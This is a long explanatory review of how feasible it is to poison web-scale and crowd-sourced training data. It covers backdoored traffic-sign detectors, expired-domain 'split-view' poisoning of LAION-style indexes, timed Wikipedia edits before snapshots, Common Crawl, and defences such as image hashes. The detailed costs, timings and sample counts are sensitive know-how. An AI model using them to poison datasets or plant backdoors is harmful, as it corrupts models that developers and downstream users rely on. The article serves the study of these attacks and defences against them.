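# How feasible it is to poison large scraped and crowd-sourced training datasets

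## How training data is gathered and what a poisoning attack needs

Data poisoning means deliberately putting harmful samples or labels into a machine-learning model's training data. The first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, now lists three families of attack on machine learning: poisoning, fooling a finished model, and extracting private information from one. Poisoning matters more than it did in 2006 because the makers of large models no longer assemble their data by hand. They copy pictures and text from the public web, reuse datasets that others have published, record data from their machines in use, and pay people to label the result. An outsider might insert harmful data at any of these points.

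A perception model identifies objects, lanes, regions or signals in data from cameras, radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In a car or robot, the software that decides how to move uses the model's output, so an error planted in the model can cause a wrong movement.

### Where a perception model's data comes from

The largest body of data goes into training the backbone, the part of the model that turns pixels into a numerical description that later parts use to find cars or lane markings. Developers seldom train a backbone from scratch on driving scenes. According to *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), camera-based 3D perception commonly relies on pretrained, general-purpose image backbones. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), a driving model's composite driving score was more than 15 points higher when its backbone started from pretrained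 weights instead of random ones.

Much of that earlier training uses pictures from the web. For *DINOv3* (2025), a widely reused backbone, Meta's researchers collected about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and kept 1.689 billion of them. *MOJITO* (2026) starts its driving model from the released DINOv3 weights and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its backbone on a mix of web collections such as LAION-2B and road images from the driving datasets OpenDV, nuPlan and Waymo.

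Training data also comes from driving datasets that companies and universities record and publish. Companies that operate vehicles or robots can add fleet data, the sensor recordings that deployed machines send back for training. Most of this data cannot be used to train a detector until annotators have drawn boxes or assigned labels. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026), a study of attacks on LiDAR detectors, describes some pipelines that pool annotations from crowds or outside firms and then review them, and some driving companies that gather and label everything in house.

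*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two main forms in which web data reaches its users, because they can be poisoned in different ways. One is the dataset index, a published list of web addresses with captions or labels, from which each user downloads the images separately. LAION-5B, the parent collection of LAION-2B, is an index of five billion such entries. Its images would fill several hundred terabytes, and storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Because users download the images after the maintainer compiled the list, the image at an address may have changed in the meantime. An outsider who gains control of an address can therefore replace its image, but can't change the caption or the list.

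A snapshot is a copy of changing web content that a curator takes at a set time and distributes unchanged, so every user gets the same copy. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both issue snapshots regularly. Snapshots are most vulnerable to malicious edits made just before copying, because later corrections to the live page do not reach copies already taken.

Private pools, such as the one used to train DINOv3, belong to neither group because outsiders have no list to consult and no collection date to target. Anyone can post a picture publicly, but an outsider cannot know whether it was included.

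### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give an example in *BadNets* that the literature often returns to. They used a detector for American traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images, in which every sign had a box around it and one of three labels: stop, speed limit or warning. They copied some training images and added a picture about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the run. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained the detector on the original and altered images together.

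The detector acquired a backdoor, meaning behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. Here the trigger was the sticker, but it can also be a phrase or an object.

Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. With the yellow square, average clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on untouched data. The attack success rate was 90.3%, so the detector labeled about nine in ten stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A customer who tested this detector on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject it. Cruder poisoning, which damages a model on every input, is easier to catch because, as NIST notes, it visibly lowers the usual performance figures.

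Average accuracy makes the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it was. On clean speed-limit signs, the unpoisoned detector scored 88.3%, while the detector poisoned with the yellow square scored 82.9% and the one poisoned with the bomb scored 76.3%. A customer who compared each class against a trusted baseline might have become suspicious. The yellow square also lowers the accuracy of an unpoisoned detector, which fell from 90.0% to 82.0% in a related test when signs carried the sticker. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the same triggered images are also tested on an unpoisoned model.

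For object detectors and for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, researchers replace accuracy with the usual scores for those tasks. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define attack success for these models as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model misbehaves as the attacker intended. The intended misbehaviour might be missing a pedestrian in one paper and mislabelling one in another, so their success rates are not comparable.

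### How many samples, and with what labels

The size of an attack also has two measures. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and the poisoning count is the number of poisoned samples. Papers usually fix the rate, so the count depends on the size of the dataset. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of which images are best for an attacker to alter, sets the attacker's budget by multiplying the rate by the size of the dataset and rounding down.

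An attack can look easier or harder depending on whether the poisoned data is measured as a percentage or a count. One per cent of the 8,612 traffic-sign images is 86 images, while one per cent of the DINOv3 training set is nearly 17 million. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the percentage is not useful for comparing attacks, because an attack's success at the same percentage can depend strongly on dataset size. For language models, success seems to depend on the count, since Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough across a more than twentyfold range of corpus sizes.

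Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned samples are labelled correctly. Gu and colleagues used dirty-label poisoning, in which the labels are wrong, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. A clean-label version of the same attack would put the sticker on genuine speed-limit signs and leave their labels alone, in the hope that the detector would learn to associate the sticker with speed-limit signs. This is harder because the detector can learn the sign itself and ignore the sticker, whereas a false label forces it to connect the sticker with the label. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, though it considers them more realistic. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks wrongly described as clean-label used visibly distorted images, including one of a cat altered past recognition.

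### Five conditions for a real attack

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker a comfortable position. In their scenario a customer sends a model out for training, and the trainer is the attacker, free to add samples, choose labels and adjust the training settings. A stranger who wants the same result through scraped or crowd-sourced data has to meet five conditions:

1. The harmful sample enters the dataset.
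2. It carries a label that teaches the wanted association.
3. Enough such samples survive the developer's selection.
4. The behaviour survives later training.
5. Someone can show the trigger to the deployed system through its own sensors.

Failure at any one of them defeats the attack. Most papers assume entry and test only some of the rest.

Carlini and colleagues complained that a very large literature "first presumes an adversary can modify a training dataset" and only then studies the damage. They suggested this neglect of how attackers gain access as one explanation for the absence, as far as they knew, of real attacks on web-scale datasets. Their own work closed part of the gap by showing that anyone could buy expired domains to which published indexes still point. Later papers still presume access. *SCR* (2026), on detecting poisoned samples, assumes a malicious contributor who can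 alter the images they supply and, where the attack requires it, the labels. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), on segmentation for driving, assumes the attacker can change both images and labels in a small part of the training set, and *BadDreamer* (2026) assumes the attacker can insert video clips into the data for fine-tuning a driving model.

Other papers do name a route into the training data. The attacker in *3S-Attack* (2025) publishes samples online and waits for someone to collect them, or works as an outside collection or labelling firm. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a scenario in which a poisoned dataset is uploaded to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Describing a route doesn't show how often it would work. In its guidance, NIST describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world, but also accepts that an attacker with little money could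 control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Both can be true if the difficulty depends on the source, with a public list of web addresses far more exposed than a company's own recordings.

An attacker's ability to falsify labels depends on the source of the data. Someone who owns a web address listed in a dataset's index cannot edit its caption, but can mislabel the sample by replacing the picture so that the caption becomes false. For driving datasets, Parsons and Li regard false labels as unrealistic wherever people or programs review annotations, and they note that four earlier attacks on LiDAR detectors all depended on them. They also argue that in-house labelling leaves an attacker no natural way to alter labels, but offer no measurements to support this. Souly and colleagues, writing about language models, note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside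 suppliers, which an adversary could infiltrate, and that few researchers have studied how feasible this is. Some backbones, such as DINOv3, are self-supervised, meaning that they learn from images alone, so the method of the stop-sign attack cannot be used on them because it depends on swapping a label.

Developers discard most of the data they collect. DINOv3's curation kept about one image in ten. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a pool of roughly 2 billion web images that yielded about 134 million for a training corpus of 161 million, with the rest coming from existing datasets. At these rates, random selection would keep about 100 of 1,000 planted images in the DINOv3 set and 67 in the other. Both pipelines favour images similar to those in chosen reference datasets, so a planted image that resembled a reference image would be more likely to be kept,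 and an unusual one less likely. Poisoning experiments generally skip this selection step. Souly and colleagues mixed their documents straight into the training data, so their figure of 250 documents is the number that must reach training, and an attacker might have to plant many more.

Ordinary choices in initial training can weaken an attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran published attacks under more usual conditions, and the success rate of one backdoor method fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a more common network design. The success rates of two attacks that work without a trigger fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19% when training included routine random flips and crops of the images.

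Gu and colleagues did test later training. They retrained the final layers of their poisoned American detector on clean Swedish signs and left the earlier, feature-extracting layers unchanged. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a detector that had never been poisoned. The trigger still reduced accuracy but no longer produced a specific wrong answer. They could increase the loss by multiplying the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger, but someone who only contributes data can't do that. Developers also differ in how much they retrain. *MOJITO* fine-tunes its DINOv3 backbone, whereas the driving model in *The Constant Eye* (2026) keeps DINOv3 frozen and trains only the parts after it. Freezing would preserve any odd response to a trigger inside the backbone, but the new parts may or may not turn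 that response into a wrong steering decision.

Finally, the trigger has to work in the physical world. Gu and colleagues added their stickers digitally and could not match them to the angle of each sign. When they then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's confidence about one photograph, not an attack success rate, and no vehicle was moving. Abbasi and colleagues report from later experiments with physical objects that such triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. In *Mirage* the trigger is a cluster of 250 LiDAR points that Parsons and Li digitally inserted into recorded scenes. They consider an object with that signature physically plausible, but leave open whether it would work as a practical attack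 on the road.

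## Buying expired domains to change the images in a published dataset

Website owners lease their domain names for short periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name. A dataset index published before the sale still points to the old addresses, so the buyer can change the images that people download. Carlini and colleagues built an attack that exploits this and called it split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the index and the person who later downloads from it see different images at the same address.

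Once a listed domain has expired, someone else can register it and serve a different picture at the old address. People who download the dataset after that store the new picture under the old caption. The attacker does not need to know who will download the dataset or when, because the substitution lasts as long as the attacker keeps paying for the domain. The list is public, so the attacker needs no inside knowledge.

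The attacker still can't change the captions. In seven of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, software copied the captions from the HTML of the original pages. In the other three, which are collections of faces, the label is the name of the person shown. But a buyer can read the index beforehand and choose domains whose captions are useful. An attacker who wants a model to mistake some picture for an apple has to find enough captions that mention apples on domains that are for sale.

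Attackers have long bought expired domains to exploit the trust still attached to them. They have taken over the domains of defunct banks, and of sites from which other web pages load code, to spread malware or steal data.

### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres in different places. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed to find it, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it for sale in August. They excluded names that speculators already held, because buying those is slow and expensive. They ignored other ways of changing an image, such as breaking into a working website, so their figures understate what a more capable attacker could change.

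They then ranked the domains for sale by images per dollar. A buyer with a modest budget could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. The budget is $1,000 in the version of the paper accepted for a 2024 security conference, but $10,000 in another version that gives the same range. The larger figure is safer to quote, and an individual could still afford it.

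The paper's best-known figure is that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an index of about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. That share is about 40,000 images, at 0.15 cents each. Carlini and colleagues chose 0.01% as a yardstick because earlier attacks on models trained with uncurated data had often succeeded by poisoning that share of the data, although the attackers in those experiments could also write the captions.

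A dataset can be vulnerable to this attack on the day it is released. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M, an index of 747 million images, on its release date, 30 August 2022. Expired domains that had hosted 0.15% of its images, or about 1.1 million, could already be bought for less than $10,000 in total. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the earliest had lapsed before the release.

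### Who still downloads from the lists

Buying a domain affects only later downloads, so the attack works only if people are still downloading the dataset. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the requests they received over six months from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so they never put a false image into anyone's data.

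The domains received about 15 million requests a month. About 77% of them carried the browser label that img2dataset, a popular tool for downloading image datasets, sent with its requests, so most of the traffic probably came from that tool. Because web crawlers and other internet users also made requests, Carlini and colleagues used two tests to identify the internet addresses that were downloading a dataset. An address had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and at least half of its requests to their domains had to be for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, an early set of about three million captioned images, 2,401 addresses made requests in a typical month and 64 passed both tests.

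The order of the requests supports this interpretation. An index lists its images in random order, and the visitors who passed the tests mostly requested them in that order. A crawler following links would not be expected to do so. Some visitors finished in a few hours, and others took weeks.

By this count, people downloaded the ten datasets more than 800 times in the six months, and even the least popular ones had at least three downloads a month. The count is probably too low, because it assumes each download comes from a single internet address, although some users spread the work over several, and it leaves out people who fetch only a subset. The billion-image indexes had fewer complete downloads than smaller recent ones because people mostly use them as a source for selections such as LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of more attractive images. Request logs don't show who the downloaders were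 or whether they trained a model on the data, so it is unknown how many of these downloads would have led to a poisoned model.

### A search for earlier attacks

Because the weakness had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and whose images had also changed.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for this attack in Conceptual Captions, for which the original images were available. Among domains hosting more than ten images, a comparison of how similar the pictures looked found one that fitted the pattern of this attack. It belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image. An exact comparison of the files found two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let their registration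 lapse for a while and had re-encoded the pictures.

The search of LAION-400M was much weaker. Nobody had kept the original images, so Carlini and colleagues could compare only numerical descriptions of the old and new images. By this measure, 183 million images, close to half the dataset, had changed by August 2022, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. An attacker who replaced a thousand pictures on a handful of domains could easily have escaped this search. It also ended in August 2022, before the paper made the attack public.

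### A test from caption to trained model

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether a model would learn the false pairs. They trained a version of CLIP, which learns from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar numerical descriptions. The model classifies a picture by comparing its description with those of a list of class names and choosing the closest. To change the answer for one picture, an attacker has to bring its description close to that of the wrong name.

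Carlini and colleagues chose ten class names that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images hosted on domains that could be bought cheaply. For each name, they picked one unrelated picture and used it to replace the images for 1,000 captions containing that name. The domains needed for all ten names would have cost at most $1,000, but the researchers made the replacements only in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a model on the whole dataset, and it gave six of the ten pictures the name the attacker wanted.

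Carlini and colleagues also tried to get ten other pictures, all harmless, flagged as unsafe by the software that filters the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP's descriptions to decide whether a picture is unsafe for viewing. They put 1,000 copies of each picture under captions that the LAION index marks as unsafe, again on domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The filter then flagged 90% of the pictures, or nine of the ten. Elsewhere the paper gives the rate as "above 90%", which with ten pictures could only mean all of them.

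Each picture had 1,000 poisoned samples, a poisoning rate of 0.00025%. That is one fortieth of the share that $60 would buy, but it would not necessarily cost one fortieth as much, because the $60 pays for the cheapest images whatever their captions, and this test needed captions with particular words. All 20 pictures went into a single training run to save money, so the model saw 20,000 poisoned samples in total, or 0.005% of its data. The success rates are rough because they come from one run with ten pictures per aim. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

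This result is narrower than a backdoor like the one in the stop-sign experiment, which also worked on signs that weren't in the training data. The CLIP attack used no trigger and caused an error on one picture, which the model was trained on 1,000 times with a false caption. Someone could use such an attack to make an image generator suppress a particular photograph. An attack on a moving vehicle's camera would have to work on new images, because the camera never records exactly the same image twice. Carlini and colleagues didn't test whether replacing images while leaving the captions unchanged could plant a triggered backdoor.

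The 1,000 copies were also identical, so a developer who removes duplicates before training, as many now do, would have kept very few of them. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a large training set that was filtered first by removing repeated addresses and near-exact copies, then with a model that recognises cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of the same picture. The last step alone removed 5.22 million images. The CLIP experiment shows that a model can learn from the swapped images if they reach training, but not that they would get through a modern selection process.

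### Publishing a fingerprint of each image

A simple defense against split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every image along with its address. A hash is a short code computed from the bytes of a file, and changing even one byte produces a different code. The download tool can compute the hash of each file it receives and discard the file if its hash differs from the published one, so a picture substituted by an attacker who has bought the domain won't enter the dataset.

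In 2022, only two of the ten datasets, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Neither had an official download tool. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each and found that only one per dataset could check the hashes. One version of LAION-5B included a hash of each image's address and caption, which could not be used to detect a changed image. COYO-700M included perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image is resized or compressed. These do not stop a deliberate swap, because an attacker can alter the replacement image until its hash matches the original's.

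After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers began publishing cryptographic hashes for six of the datasets: both Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset that checks images against their hashes.

Websites often resize or recompress their images or replace them with sharper copies, and after any of these harmless changes the hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had a complete copy from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original bytes. A user who insisted on matching hashes would therefore have kept a third of the original dataset and discarded 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless.

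This drawback helps to explain why a well-known defence went unused. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade had lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without hashes after they posted their paper. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The reviewers are right that the attack teaches little about cryptography, but it can still harm anyone who downloads a dataset without checking it.

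A hash also protects an image only from the day someone computes it. LAION, the non-profit research organisation that publishes the LAION datasets, says it computed the hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues (LAION, 2024). The image addresses came from web crawls up to September 2022. If somebody had replaced an image between the crawl and the hashing, the replacement would match its hash and pass the check. Nothing suggests that this happened, but LAION had discarded the images after its crawl, so it had no originals to compare.

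### Address lists in 2025 and 2026

LAION's datasets are still lists of addresses. In *Questions, answered*, LAION tells researchers to rebuild the images by downloading them and suggests using img2dataset. The largest dataset is now Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. LAION released it in August 2024, having withdrawn LAION-5B the previous December after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION compared the hashes meant to prevent poisoning with lists of known illegal images from child-protection organisations, and removed the matching links without opening them.

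In its announcement, LAION presents the hashes as a guarantee that no unknown image can enter a training set built from the links. That holds only for users who compare the hash of each image they download with the published one. The usual download tool, *img2dataset*, computes a hash of each image and stores it with the caption, but the comparison was off by default in October 2026, according to the tool's page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The developers recommend turning it on to users who "want to be extra safe", and mention that some of the images it rejects are still good.

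The stored hash does not make it easy to check a dataset later, either. By default the tool computes SHA-256 hashes, whereas LAION's announcement and the tool's own example for LAION-5B use an older method, MD5. Hashes from the two methods can't be compared. The tool also shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels by default and doesn't keep the original bytes. Someone who used the default settings would therefore have to download all the images again to check them against the MD5 list.

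The same page has example commands for most of the large public collections, including both Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M, LAION-5B and several of its subsets, and COYO-700M. It also covers the newer indexes CommonPool, with 12.8 billion captioned images, and DataComp-1B, a selection of 1.4 billion of them. Video datasets use the format as well. LAION's *Open by default* lists one with 1.3 billion video addresses, of which LAION has downloaded 80 million. Those addresses are specific to particular video platforms, which are much less likely than small websites to let their domains lapse, so buying expired domains would probably achieve little there.

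Smaller datasets with human labels can have the same weakness. Incidents1M contains more than a million disaster photographs that people have checked and sorted into 43 categories, such as floods and fires, but its makers distribute only the labels and the images' web addresses. Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026), in *Theia*, set out to rebuild 100,000 of the images. Many addresses had stopped working, at a rate they call unpredictable, so they wrote a program to draw a replacement from the remaining 1.7 million links whenever a download failed. The program checked that each file was complete and was not an error page under an image's name. These checks do not establish that the photograph is the one the annotators saw.

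Giano and colleagues then had two models caption the recovered images and asked a third whether the captions mentioned the disaster categories the annotators had assigned. The captions covered only 46% of the categories. The researchers attribute the gap to cautious captioning and mistakes in the original labels. Some photographs may also have changed since the annotators saw them, which would have the same effect, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart without hashes of the originals.

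An address that still works can return the wrong content. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested thousands of ordinary web pages and found that 20.9% of those that servers reported as successfully delivered lacked the page's main content. Most of the failures were empty page frames, checks for automated visitors or error messages. Parked domains, which show a placeholder for a former or future site, accounted for only 27 of 4,560 successful responses. These figures are for web pages, and an image download tool can reject an error page because it is not a picture. The tool would accept an image such as the speculator's advertisement that Carlini and colleagues found in Conceptual Captions.

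The original captions have become less important because developers of image generators now commonly replace them with longer, model-written descriptions of each image. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, released such descriptions for about 490 million images, most of them from DataComp and LAION subsets. Recaptioning weakens split-view poisoning if the attacker swaps the image before the model describes it, because the new description then matches the swapped image. It gives no protection if the swap happens afterwards and a user combines the published descriptions with freshly downloaded images. The new descriptions might even be easier to exploit, since they name far more of what the original images contained.

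Other developers distribute the images themselves. The dataset that Aubin and colleagues built contains 103.8 million images, including 46.3 million from LAION's English-language index, 18.5 million from COYO and 6.2 million from Conceptual Captions 12M. All its users receive the same files, so buying an expired domain now can't change them. But a false image would reach every user if it was already at its address when Aubin and colleagues downloaded it and it passed their selection. The checks they outline compare the images with one another and score their quality and safety, but don't compare them with the hashes that LAION published.

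## Editing public pages just before a snapshot is taken

People who train models on Wikipedia's text start from a snapshot, often called a dump, because the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an influential early language model.

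Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and vandalism is common there, but it seldom reaches a snapshot because volunteers and automatic tools undo most of it quickly. In 2022 Wikimedia took a snapshot of English Wikipedia twice a month. An edit made at a random moment and undone ten minutes later had about a one in 2,000 chance of appearing in a snapshot.

A vandal who knows roughly when the snapshot software will reach an article is much more likely to get false text into the snapshot, even if an editor removes the text within the hour. Carlini and colleagues named this attack frontrunning poisoning.

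### Estimating when the software reaches an article

Copying English Wikipedia for a snapshot took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number at a steady pace. They therefore reached a given article at about the same point in every run, so the timing of the last run was a good predictor of the next. Wikimedia also published the progress of each snapshot as it ran.

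Wikimedia didn't publish when it copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues inferred the times from the public edit history and from which edits the snapshot contained. The inferred times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. When the researchers used one snapshot to predict the next, most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the times they later inferred. Because the inferred times had their own error, they added the two errors and concluded that an attacker could predict the true time to within an hour on average.

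They then measured how long bad edits last, using every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by the words editors typically use in their comments. About 35% of reversions came more than 30 minutes after the edit they undid, and about 32% after more than an hour. On these figures, roughly a third of well-timed edits would survive long enough to enter the snapshot.

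These lifetimes are rough estimates. Carlini and colleagues assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which understates how long older damage lasted. The count omits false text that nobody noticed, but it includes honest mistakes and disputes between editors, which may well last longer than crude vandalism.

### The 6.5% estimate

An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives other editors more time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues tried different margins between the edit and the snapshot, and kept the one that worked best across all articles. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, counting an edit only if it came before the earliest time the software could have copied the article and survived until the latest possible time. With the best margin, 6.5% of edits would have entered the snapshot.

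Carlini and colleagues describe this as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but an attacker would have to edit every article within about a day to do that. They accept that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive addresses would probably prevent it. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single timed edit gets into the snapshot, which is at least one in fifteen. In the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 false documents were enough to poison a model. Getting that many into the snapshot would take about 3,850 edits at one in fifteen, or about 800 at the cruder estimate of one in three. Either number would be conspicuous coming from one account.

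The estimate could be too high because Carlini and colleagues chose the best margin with hindsight, which a real attacker couldn't do, although they think a longer record of past snapshots would allow nearly as good a choice. It could also be too low because they allowed the attacker only one attempt at each article, whereas a persistent attacker could put the false text back after every reversion.

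Carlini and colleagues worked entirely from public records and made no edits, because they considered it unethical to insert false text to see how long it lasted. They based their prediction of copying times on real snapshots, but they inferred from other people's edits that a malicious edit would get through. They reported the problem to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

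In the same analysis of 35 other languages, the share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the copying times are easier to predict. The lowest figures may understate the risk. Where edits are rare, as in Slovak and Slovenian, the record gives only a rough estimate of the copying time, and the pessimistic method then produces a very small number whatever the real risk. Non-English models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia; the multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia.

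### Random order, or a delay before release

One of the two remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed is for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep false text in place for the whole run to be sure it was copied. They estimated that vandalism takes 2.5 hours to detect on average. If Wikimedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have a 10.5% chance of being live when its article was copied, so the remedy would protect 89.5% of articles.

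The remaining 10.5% is not comparable with the 6.5% estimated for the attack without any remedy, because the 6.5% is a lower bound that assumes worst-case timing and the 10.5% is an average. The fairer comparison is with the rough estimate that a third of timed edits would survive, which means random order would cut the attacker's chances by about two-thirds. Random order would help less against someone who used new accounts to restore the false text after each reversion.

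The other remedy is to delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore leave about a tenth of the vandalism in place, compared with half after five minutes. Neither remedy helps much with articles that get little attention, languages with few moderators, or edits that look correct to a human reader and affect only a model.

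Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, but apparently for reasons other than poisoning. In January 2026, it decided to publish a new type of export alongside the old files, issue both only once a month, and mark the old full-content files as deprecated (Wikimedia, 2026). It recommended the new files as more stable. The plan in Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* was to guarantee a level of service and then switch off the old export. The stated aims include neither random order nor a delay for review. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer chances each year, but does not make the remaining snapshots harder to predict.

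The new export comes from an internal table, which Wikimedia keeps up to date from a live stream of edits. An article's place in a queue should therefore matter less. But if the export has a single cut-off for the whole encyclopedia, an attacker would only have to predict that one moment. A periodic job compares the table with Wikimedia's databases to find missing or mismatched revisions, but it won't catch vandalism, because a false edit that is in both places will match. Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) also describes SHA-256 checksums, which let users confirm that a file arrived intact but can't reveal a false sentence that was already in it.

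The old system still produces the pages-articles file, which holds the text of articles without their past versions or discussion pages. A Wikimedia engineer said during the 2026 changeover that there was no plan to remove it. This is the natural file to use for someone who wants only article text to train a model. If the old system still processes articles in a fixed order, the timing attack should remain possible there. The 6.5% figure is for the 2022 system, and there seems to be no newer measurement for either type of file.

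### Common Crawl has no moderators

Common Crawl visits about three billion web pages for each snapshot, and its crawler's arrival is harder to predict than that of Wikimedia's software. Nagel (2022), an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* that it chooses new addresses using a ranking of websites and a random factor, with a limit on the number from each site. He gave a similar account in *URL seeds* (Allison, 2024), saying that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses go into the starting sample.

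Random timing protects Common Crawl less than it would protect Wikipedia. Precise timing helps a Wikipedia vandal because somebody will soon undo the edit. Most websites have nobody who will undo such changes, so an attacker who owns a site, perhaps after buying its expired domain, can leave a false page up until the crawler comes.

The remedies for Wikipedia depend on editors who can recognise a bad change. Common Crawl has no such editors and no trusted original to compare a page with, and a legitimate page may change completely from one crawl to the next. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could trust a caption and image only if the pair appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. They leave the details to later work, because the right rule depends on how each user processes the data.

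Common Crawl's size gives some protection against poisoning, but filtering it into smaller datasets can remove that protection. One megabyte of text is a few billionths of a Common Crawl archive, but if it passed the filtering for CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, it would make up 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken in Ethiopia and Kenya.

### Which snapshots matter to perception

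Wikipedia's snapshots contain the editable text of its pages but no pictures, so false text in them cannot directly poison a camera detector or an image-only backbone such as DINOv3. Vision-language models are more exposed because they usually include a language model trained on large amounts of web text. A false statement about a road sign might affect how such a model interprets a picture of that sign. The 6.5% estimate covers only whether the text enters the snapshot.

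Common Crawl matters more for image models, because LAION took its image addresses and captions from it. An attacker whose page is crawled before the index is built can write the caption as well as choose the picture, whereas the buyer of an expired domain can only choose the picture. LAION used CLIP to drop pairs whose caption fitted the picture badly, so an obviously false caption might not have survived. A correct caption on a picture that contained a trigger would have had a better chance.

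A developer training a driving model to find roads could match recorded drives to a public, crowd-sourced map and treat the mapped roads as correct labels. A false edit to the map would then become a false label. If the developer copied the map at a predictable time, an attacker could frontrun the copy by making the edit just beforehand.

People do vandalize maps that volunteers edit. *Defacing the map* (Ballatore, 2014) studied reported incidents in WikiMapia and OpenStreetMap and sorted them by type, including play, ideology, invented places, art, commercial sabotage and spam. Volunteers patrol the maps and report damage, with some help from automated tools. Those tools were still scarce in 2022, when *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* introduced a model that checks all the changes a user makes in one session for vandalism. Both papers deal with damage to the map itself.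 There seem to be no published measurements of edits made just before a map is copied, or of how such edits affect a perception model trained on the copy.

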